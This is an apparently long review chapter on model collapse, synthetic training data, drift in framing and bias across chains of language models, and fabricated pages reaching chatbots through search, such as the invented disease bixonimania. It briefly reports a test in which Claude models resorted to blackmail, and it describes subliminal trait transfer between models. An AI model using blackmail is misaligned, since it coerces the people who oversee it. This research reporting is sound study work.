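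A verifier checks whether an output is correct, for example by running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It keeps 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of those it keeps are right. If the verifier instead makes the same mistakes as the model and passes 95% of right and wrong answers alike, the share stays at 60%. Only the first verifier adds information that the model lacks, although both pass the same percentage of right answers.

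Le distinguishes useful filters from harmful ones by whether their standard comes from the world or from what the system already contains. Le did not test verifiers and relies on other researchers' work, including a finding by Yi and colleagues that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. A weak check may not help much, as Song and colleagues found when they checked only that programs compiled. A verifier also cannot restore a rare fact that the model never generates, because it only selects from the answers it receives.

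### Finding synthetic text in a training set

A developer can also try to remove synthetic text before training. Le cites a study by Drayson and colleagues in which selecting text with a machine-writing detector prevented collapse. Le attributes this to the detector penalising features that models overuse, which counteracts the narrowing that a resemblance filter encourages.

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to score a whole collection of text, so that errors on single documents average out. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of phrases falls from common to rare, and how much three small language models differ in the probability they assign to the text. Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the three models tend to assign it more similar probabilities. The tool then calculates how far the collection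 is from a sample of text written before language models were widely used, adjusting for overlap among the three measures.

Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so they can look synthetic. A simple cut-off on the synthetic-text score raised about four times as many false alarms as intended, and the researchers had to calibrate it separately for each field. The score still ranked collections well by how much synthetic text they contained when that text came from a model family that was new to it. But deleting more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. A developer who doesn't know the true share could delete the rare human writing that the filtering was meant to protect. The tests were small and covered only English.

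### Synthetic data made on purpose

Some synthetic data clearly helps. Models with fewer than 10 million weights can write simple, coherent English after training on TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In post-training, models also learn from their own successful attempts at problems whose answers can be checked. Claude models resorted to blackmail much less often in a test after Kutasov and colleagues trained them on model-written documents and stories.

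In each of these cases, the training text came from a model but carried something the student model lacked, so the loop was not closed. The small models learned from much larger ones, the answer checks showed which attempts had succeeded, and Anthropic's researchers decided what kind of behaviour the documents should describe.

The benefits are also specific to simple English, solvable problems and behavior in a test. They do not establish that adding synthetic text would improve a leading model's general knowledge. A model trained on another model's text can also learn its mistakes. For example, a model that learns from TinyStories has no human text to correct an odd habit it picks up from GPT-4.

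### Several models in one loop

Most collapse experiments follow one model, but the web contains text from many. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a set of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m. Each copy trained on its own share and wrote continuations of those articles. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

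A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds, but groups of four had the lowest over all ten. Groups of 16 started badly because each model was trained on little text, but they improved over time. With a larger version of OPT, groups of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic data with real articles helped the single model most but barely changed which group size was best.

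Hodel and West suggest that a model learns more from another's output than from its own. But models in larger groups also trained on less text. In a group of 16, each model trained on only a sixteenth as much per round, so bad data could change it less. Hodel and West acknowledge that this contributes to the difference once the data have become poor, but conclude from further tests that it cannot explain all of it. All the models also began as identical copies, so the experiment provides little evidence about companies whose models differ from the start.

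In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three different models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, read from a shared pool of text without retraining them. The pool began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin, and added one of those answers to the pool.

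The models started with different perspectives but converged on almost the same answer. A measure of the distance between their average answers fell from more than 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers also became less varied. The design may explain part of this, because the models read about 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and larger random samples from the same pool resemble each other more. Still, the models converged even though no text was removed from the pool. All 20 human posts were still there at the end and made up a tenth of what the models could read.

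## How bias and framing pass from model to model

Models that read each other's text can drift towards a common view, as they did in the cryptocurrency experiment, even if none of them invents facts. A model can drop a "may", apply a finding to people the study didn't cover, or leave out one side of a dispute, and the next model may see only the altered version.

### What a single rewrite changes

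Conclusions in language model summaries are often broader than those in the research they describe. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it referred to a whole category without specifying how many of its members, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

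Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the totals for the first three to 93, 80 and 87. On full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models tested as for experts summarising the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted even a change from "did not" to "does not" as a generalisation, and they did not check whether the broader claims were true.

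Newer models also change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did. When the models only paraphrased scientific findings, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though two were roughly balanced on the scientific sentences. Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but certainty still changed in about 40% of the scientific rewrites.

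Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. No technical setting reliably solves it either. Making the output less random reduced overgeneralisation in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee but increased changes in certainty in those by Belem and colleagues.

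A model may overstate a source even when it can recognise the overstatement. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the models' searches, and asked the models whether anybody had studied the questions. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of them unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Those answers usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having mostly answered it. Across the six systems tested, 34 of 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when asked to check the papers separately. Building the answers from these separate judgements raised the share in which Astra plainly called the question unstudied to 95%.

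Framing can also depend on which parts of a paper a model can access. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes a test in which one model, in some fields, interpreted a paper's main result as more certain when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A search tool without access to the full paper may therefore start with the more certain version of the result.

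Model summaries are sometimes less positive than their sources. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the older models it covers changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of summaries of interviews and product reviews. When summarizing reviews, they tended to play down praise.

### Why a chain drifts towards what its learners expect

One altered summary may do little harm, but a chain of them can shift a claim consistently in one direction. The theory of iterated learning describes this as a process in which each learner sees some evidence, forms a belief, and produces the evidence for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possibility before seeing any evidence. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the evidence, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior.

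Suppose that every learner gives hypothesis A a prior of 0.7 and hypothesis B a prior of 0.3. Each sees one statement, which favours the true hypothesis with probability 0.8. After a statement favouring A, the posterior for A is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

After a statement favouring B, the same calculation gives about 0.37. If B is true, the first learner has a 20% chance of seeing a statement for A and an 80% chance of seeing one for B. Its overall chance of believing A is therefore 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.48.

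The learner now picks a belief at random according to its posterior and makes a statement that favours this belief with probability 0.8. The next learner treats that statement as evidence about the world and does the same:

| Learner | Chance of believing A if B is true | Chance of believing A if A is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.71 |
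| After many steps | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The chain of learners eventually loses all information about the truth and converges to the learners' prior. Statements then occur exactly as often as the learners expected before seeing any evidence, so on average the evidence no longer changes their beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish proved the general result in 2007. Unlike the neutral drift that removes rare words, this process moves the expected belief predictably toward the prior.

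Giving each learner more statements slows the drift but doesn't change its limit. With ten statements per learner, the chance of believing A when B is true is about 0.04 after one step and 0.30 after ten, but it still tends to 0.70. The limit falls to about 0.50 if each learner sees one statement from the previous learner and one fresh statement from the world.

The result also depends on how learners choose. If they always pick the more probable hypothesis, the example settles at 0.50, because each learner believes the statement it sees. With a prior of 0.85 for A, such learners would choose A whatever they saw. Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, so it is safer to use the theory to predict a pull towards a model's built-in tendencies than to predict a particular percentage.

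### Passing a text down a chain of models

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied this kind of change with transmission chains, in which each participant reproduces the previous one's version of a story or picture, as in the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to Bartlett's studies of memory. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models and found that properties such as length, positivity and toxicity could drift towards particular levels, depending on the model, the instructions and the starting text.

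In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built on this work and on a 2023 study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts through chains of 100 steps, and ran each chain 100 times. At each step, a new copy of the model received only the previous version of the text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent.

| What the researchers measured | At the start | After 100 steps |
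| --- | --- | --- |
| Details kept from a news story about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of that story | 195 words | About 50 words |
| Range of certainty among ten texts, on a 10-point scale | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Viewpoints kept from a text about privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Versions of that text acknowledging trade-offs | 100% | 59% |

Most of the details disappeared within 20 steps. The city's name always remained, but half the hedges were gone after one step. Some of this loss was what the researchers had requested, since the instruction asked for the important parts. The privacy text changed from a description of what different people think to a framework for understanding the issue. Readers still rated relayed texts as more credible.

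The certainty results look much like a chain settling at its prior. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolute, all ended near 4.4 out of 10 for certainty, as the tentative versions became firmer and the absolute ones more cautious. A slight trace of the original order remained after 100 steps. All ten versions were about the same subject, so the model might settle at a different level on another.

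Models shift certainty in both directions, so they do not always exaggerate. Belem and colleagues also ran short chains, in which each model paraphrased its own output up to five times. Almost all the change in scientific sentences happened in the first rewrite, while changes in radiology sentences built up over the chain. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's radiology versions that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% to 40%. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty, which may have left more for later rewrites to remove.

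Political arguments did not drift consistently to one side. When Ghafouri and Ferrara sent four competing arguments down a chain together, the final text kept 19% of the key points for a policy and 20% of those against it. It kept 25% of the points from strong arguments but only 14% from weak ones. Arguments sent alone survived at similar rates whether strong or weak, so competition for space seems to have caused most of the difference. The test covered only two issues, housing and campus speech, but it suggests that a valid minor objection can disappear even without political bias.

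### When each model learns from the last one's writing

The models' weights never changed in these chains. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether retraining produces similar drift. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B generate 50,000 passages in each of ten generations. They started each new generation from the original weights and trained it on the latest passages, so changes could pass only through the text.

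In Llama's output, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted for nearly nine. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43%. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, although "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Losing "wrung" from a sample by chance would not explain why "wringed" appeared, so the model's bias toward regular patterns must have contributed.

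Guo and colleagues also compared ordinary starting text with artificially regular text. The two versions ended with similar scores, 0.31 and 0.33, for how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. This is consistent with a shared prior, but the scores were still falling when the experiment stopped. Selecting passages by how well they conveyed information kept the score at 0.48. Discarding the same share at random made almost no difference.

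A preference for male professors does more harm than a preference for regular verbs. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote the training text for the next round. In some runs it completed biographies from their real opening words, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. The researchers also varied whether each round continued from the previous round's weights or restarted.

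In the bias test, each model read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The bias gap is an average of the differences between the model's accuracy on men and on women within each profession, with extra weight on large differences. After the initial training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points, and accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU was 42.1%.

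| Later training text | Weights | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human biographies | Continued | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Completed biographies | Continued | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| New biographies | Continued | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Completed biographies | Restarted | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| New biographies | Restarted | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The gap grew after training on every kind of synthetic text but not after training on human text, which suggests that the model's own writing strengthened the bias. It grew even when training restarted each round, so the bias could pass through text alone. General knowledge also declined in the run that used only human text, so repeated training on a narrow collection probably explains much of that loss.

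The gap later shrank almost to its starting level in only one run. By then, the model's MMLU score had fallen to chance and it had become worse at identifying professions, so the smaller gap is poor evidence that the model had become fairer.

Results varied widely by profession. In the run with completed biographies and continued weights, the advantage for women among nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, and the advantage for men among professors grew from 22 to 31. Among fashion models, however, a 21-point advantage for women became a 24-point advantage for men in a single round. Other measures of bias also moved in different directions. In the same run, one score doubled, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell slightly, from 58% to 56%. The results are evidence of bias amplification in this small model, but they vary too much to predict how fast it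 would happen in a large one.

### How a preference can pass through numbers

A biography can carry a stereotype in its words, but a student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. This effect is called subliminal learning. In work reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After training on those numbers, the student was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

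A student model that learns to imitate a teacher model's lists of numbers can also acquire the teacher's preferences. This seems to happen because some changes to a model's weights affect both its preferences and the numbers it generates. Removing words that mention a preference would not help, because the lists contain no such words.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the effect can fail. LoRA is a training method that saves resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them, whose complexity is limited by a setting called rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. The effect faded at ranks too low or too high, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They did not find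 it in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the system prompt used in training, which introduced the model as Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt, the rate was 13%. When the weights added during training were applied only at the word "Qwen", they still produced most of the effect for cats and eagles.

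These limits make subliminal learning an unlikely way for traits to spread through ordinary web text, because web text has no fixed prompt and developers normally train all of a model's weights on it. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on output from a closely related model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so the evidence does not fully support the title's claim that the effect is purely a product of LoRA.

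### When copying makes the news more varied

Copying by models does not always make texts more alike. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated AI rewriting across 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. Within each topic, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with a model's rewrites of other articles on the same topic, then measured how similar in meaning the topic's articles were.

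Similarity among the original articles averaged 0.838, partly because many outlets used text from the national news agency, Ritzau. Replacing half of the articles with rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered the average to 0.809. When the researchers excluded articles based on agency text, similarity among the remaining originals was only 0.762, and the same kind of rewriting raised it by 0.019 to 0.044, depending on the model and the share replaced. Rewriting can therefore add variety to near-identical agency stories, even if it makes more varied coverage more alike.

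The increase in variety also depended on the instructions. The main prompt asked the model to make its version different and to use the outlet's style. Removing the request to differ cut the increase by about half, and asking for only minimal edits almost eliminated it.

When half the articles were replaced in each round, some of the added variety was later lost. After three rounds, similarity had risen from 0.809 to 0.821, still below the original 0.838. By then, 77% of all pairs consisted of two AI-written articles, and AI-written articles resembled each other more than they resembled human ones. With smaller shares replaced in each round, coverage was still becoming more varied when the simulation ended.

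Johansen and Baumann had DeepSeek-V3.2 adapt 1,700 agency articles that journalists had also adapted. The model left out 25.4% of the names of people, places and other specific things, compared with 11.8% for the journalists. It also left out slightly more of the numbers, 14.8% compared with 11.3%. Across the simulations, the conditions that produced the most varied wording tended to lose the most names and numbers.

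## Generated pages as sources for search tools and chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a page without being retrained. If somebody publishes the chatbot's answer, two pages now make the claim, and another chatbot may treat the second as support for the first.

### From page to answer and back

To come back as a source, a false claim has to get through six steps, and something could stop it at each one:

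| Step | What happens | What could stop a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing | Somebody puts the text online | An editor or a site's screening rejects it |
| Indexing | A search engine adds the page to its database | The engine leaves out sites it classes as spam |
| Ranking | The engine orders the pages that match a question | Better pages push it out of the top results |
| Retrieval | The chatbot's software gives the model a few passages | The passages include a warning or a source that disagrees |
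| Answering | The model combines the passages with what it has learned | The model notices the problem and says so |
| Republishing | A person or program posts the answer | Somebody first checks the claim against an independent source |

These steps determine R, the average number of further copies that each copy of an error produces. Suppose a false page leads to 200 false answers, people publish 1% of them, and search tools retrieve 30% of the resulting pages. Then R is 200 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.6, and the error eventually dies out. If people asked the same question twice as often, R would be 1.2 and the number of copies would grow. A check that halves any of the three numbers also halves R.

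### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to show where chatbots get their information. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The team described it in two blog posts, the first on 16 March, and in two preprints (research papers posted online without peer review).

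*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, gives the prevalence of bixonimania as about 1 in 90,000. It also says that "this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

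A specialist could have recognised the preprints as fake even without the jokes. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs mostly from green to red. The second also reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

The preprint server's screening stopped neither paper. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) has fictitious authors and is about a fictitious disease. Its publication record shows that the server received it on 15 April and approved it ten days later. The abstract does not state that the paper is a hoax, so a search tool that retrieved only the abstract would have missed the warning elsewhere in the paper.

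Chatbots were already describing the fake disease in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That article draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

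In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the chatbots usually suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions first. They suggested bixonimania, the invented condition, after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. They found that patients with more severe cases spent more time at screens. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and added that research on the mechanism was under way.

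The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and only after *Nature* had asked about it. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) points to three irrelevant references in the paper, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the journal no longer has confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. It adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server removed the second preprint on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, according to its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024).

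Newer models were still inconsistent. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, when *Nature* asked about bixonimania in March 2026, ChatGPT answered that it was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* published its report. By then a search for the word would find articles explaining the hoax, so the corrections do not show that the chatbots had become better at recognising one.

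### Search, training or invention

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax partly to show how text from Common Crawl, the web archive, gets into a model through training, but the timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from search. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, two days before the server received the first preprint. If that date is right, Copilot cannot have relied on either preprint. It could have found the blog posts through search, but a developer would have had only four weeks to collect them, train a model and release it.

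By 2026, a model could have learned about bixonimania in training, found it through search, or done both. Nobody outside the companies can fully separate the two routes for these later answers.

A chatbot can also answer a question about an invented name without having seen it anywhere. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 invented species of microbe. The instructions allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species, but in 34% of cases they classified the invented species as if it existed. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model.

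A reply to "What is bixonimania?" is therefore weak evidence that a planted page influenced the chatbot, particularly if the question also mentions blue light. A chatbot that gives the name in response to a list of symptoms almost certainly got it from somewhere, because it is very unlikely to have invented the same word by chance. Gadget Review reports that the search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence for the disease. A match with the preprint's distinctive figure of 1 in 90,000 would suggest that the preprint was the source.

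The case shows that a few pages can get a false claim into chatbots' answers when no other page contradicts it. The published accounts give examples rather than a success rate, so they don't show how often this happens. People planted this falsehood on purpose, so the case also doesn't show how often a chatbot's accidental error reaches a published page.

Nobody has established whether the journal paper's authors found the reference through a chatbot, an ordinary search or another paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by comparing chatbot answers with and without the citation.

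She also warns that others could use the same method maliciously. Her team took care to limit the harm and filled the papers with jokes, but someone promoting a useless treatment would leave the jokes out and could publish far more than four pages.

### Whether search tools favour generated text

False claims about bixonimania could reach chatbots easily because no accurate pages competed with them. Most subjects have many pages, and which ones a chatbot reads depends on how search results are ranked.

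Many search systems use a dense retriever, a neural network that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers. It ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Dai and colleagues found that dense retrievers tended to rank a passage written by a language model above a human-written passage with the same meaning, which they called source bias. Other researchers have since reported a similar bias toward generated images and videos.

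Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested where dense retrievers' preference for LLM-generated text comes from. They used two collections, one of scientific abstracts (SciFact) and one of passages that answer real search questions (NQ320K). Llama 2 had rewritten each human passage without changing its meaning. The researchers mixed the two versions and scored how well each retriever ranked the relevant human passages and the relevant rewritten ones.

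They compared retrievers at two stages. In the first, the retriever has learned only from unlabelled text. In the second, it has also learned from questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant, many of them from a widely used collection called MS MARCO. The table gives the scores for the top result, which are roughly the percentage of questions for which the relevant passage of each type came first:

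| Retriever and collection | Before labelled training: human | Before: rewritten | After labelled training: human | After: rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever, SciFact | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, SciFact | 5.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | 33.2 | 19.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

Before training on labelled data, Contriever tended to rank human text above rewritten text in both collections, while E5 did so in one and did the reverse in the other. After that training, both retrievers tended to rank rewritten text higher in both collections. This bias is therefore not inherent to dense retrievers, and different training might avoid it.

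Xion and Nejdl also trained their own version of E5 on MS MARCO alone and again found a preference for rewritten text. But that version was much worse at finding relevant passages. Its top-result score for human text in NQ320K was only 11.2, so the result is weaker evidence about the retrievers people use.

It is less clear what the retrievers learn from the labels. One theory is that they favour predictable wording, which is typical of language models. But Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable the passages were to the retrievers themselves and found that this matched relevance hardly better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that the relevant passages in the training data share superficial features, which retrievers learn to use as a shortcut and which generated text happens to have too.

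In Xion and Nejdl's experiments, training retrievers on generated passages made them strongly prefer such text. If developers train future retrievers on web pages that language models wrote, this preference could grow without anyone intending it.

A preference between two passages with the same meaning is harmless in itself, but if the rewrite has added an error or dropped a qualification, the altered version may rank first. The experiments used rewrites by Llama 2, a model from 2023, and commercial search engines rank passages by much more than their wording.

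In He and Govindan's test on Bing, sites made up mostly of AI text ranked slightly lower than others but still often appeared among the first results. For now, the number of generated pages may affect what people and chatbots find more than any preference in the ranking does.

### When answers fill the search results

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated what happens when search tools keep retrieving language models' earlier answers. They started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four factual question sets. Language models answered the questions from memory, and the researchers added those answers to the collection. In each later round, a search system retrieved documents for every question, and the models used them to write new answers. The researchers removed phrases that would reveal a model as the author, then added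 these answers to the collection too. They ran ten rounds with five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and several search methods.

At first, the generated answers usually improved search results. With BM25, a search method that matches words, the share of TriviaQA questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. A document written to answer a question is easy to find by searching for that question. The share fell slightly with some other methods and questions.

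Over the following rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer among the top five search results fell by an average of 21.4% on one set of questions and 19.4% on another. The accuracy of the models' answers stayed about the same.

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to generated text pushing human documents down the rankings. In their simulation, the human documents remained in the collection but appeared less and less often near the top. The researchers named the effect after the theory that people keep quiet when they think their views are unpopular.

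Search results can get worse without making a model's answers less accurate. Suppose that each of five independent documents has a 40% chance of containing the right answer to a question. At least one of them will contain it for 92% of questions. If all five documents repeat the same answer, and that answer is right 40% of the time, the results will contain the right answer for only 40% of questions. A model that was already giving that answer is as accurate as before, but a reader who looks through the results can no longer find a better one.

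In this simulation, errors persisted but did not compound on average. The models may still have become stuck on wrong answers to some questions. A later paper from the same group, *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), links the build-up of wrong documents to lasting failures on particular questions.

The simulation probably exaggerates how fast human text disappears from view, because it published every answer in every round, whereas real users publish only a small fraction of the answers they receive. It also used 2023 models and had no equivalent of a search engine's spam filters.

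### How "some say" keeps an error available

A chatbot that finds two conflicting accounts may repeat both without endorsing either. If one account is false, this seemingly cautious answer still gives the next writer the whole false claim. To study this, *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) distinguished the presence of a false claim from its endorsement.

Liu chose twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington, DC, in September 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston. Liu then had four recent models, one each from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, write short articles for a general audience. In each of five rounds, every model wrote two articles for each fact. Liu did not ask the models to check anything.

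After two shared rounds, the experiment split into two branches. In one, each writer received the two articles from the previous round along with other material. In the other, outside material of the same length took the place of those articles. The table shows what the 96 articles in each branch contained in the final round, as judged by GLM:

| Content of the article | With outside material | With returned articles | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
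| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| The false claim without an explicit rejection | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsement of the false claim | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Explicit rejection of the false claim | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| Endorsement of the correct claim | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

Returned articles made the false claim more common, and this change is statistically clear. They also made endorsement of the claim less common, but the interval for that change includes zero. A second judge, Qwen, found changes in the same directions. Kimi accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the complete false claim, and DeepSeek and GLM showed no change.

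In the Mars example, the number of final articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six out of eight to all eight. The articles presented the false statement as one side of a dispute about where the briefing took place. The number endorsing Houston fell from two to none, so a fact-checker who looked only for endorsements would have recorded an improvement.

The totals in both branches are high mostly because of the material Liu supplied. In every round, each writer received six items with the false account and two with the correct one. In the branch without returned articles, three out of four replacement items also gave the false account, and 85 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim. The experiment therefore cannot show how common such errors would be on the web, where the mix of accurate and false pages varies by subject.

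### Why editing one article may not help

Liu then tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would stop the next writer from repeating it. Liu edited only articles that reported the false claim without endorsing or rejecting it. In one, "Most community posts place the event in Houston" became "Most community posts place it in one location". The edited article kept the correct location, the attribution and the original word count.

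GLM and DeepSeek each wrote new articles from the original and edited versions. The first set had 48 articles per version, covering the twelve facts. Articles based on the original text contained 35 false claims that they did not reject, compared with 36 for the edited text. In a second set, the count was 36 for both versions. After reading the edited article about the Mars briefing, GLM again wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

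It could do so because the outside material still named Houston. Many of the earlier articles were also unedited, because only 28 of 60 had a suitable passage and an edit that both checking models accepted. The test therefore shows that editing some copies of a false detail has little effect while the writer can still see other copies. It does not show that removing the detail would fail if the edited article were the only source.

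One result suggests that editing the text might work in such a case. Liu tested a false quotation that he or she had already used while developing the experiment. GLM repeated the quotation in both articles based on the original text and in neither based on the edited text, and a second test gave the same result. The edit stopped DeepSeek from repeating it in the first test but not in the second.

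This may help explain why several chatbots still repeated misinformation after Full Fact published its corrections. A search tool that retrieves one correction and six copies of the false claim gives the model a mixture much like Liu's.

Liu suggests that search systems should record which pages derive from which, so that ten rewrites of one report do not count as ten independent sources. General summaries could also mention that accounts differ without repeating the false detail, although a debunking article may need to state the exact claim. No one has tested either measure in a working search engine, and copies would be hard to trace when a model has changed every sentence. The same problem arises when an author copies a reference from another paper without looking up the original work.

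## Invented references in papers, courts and books

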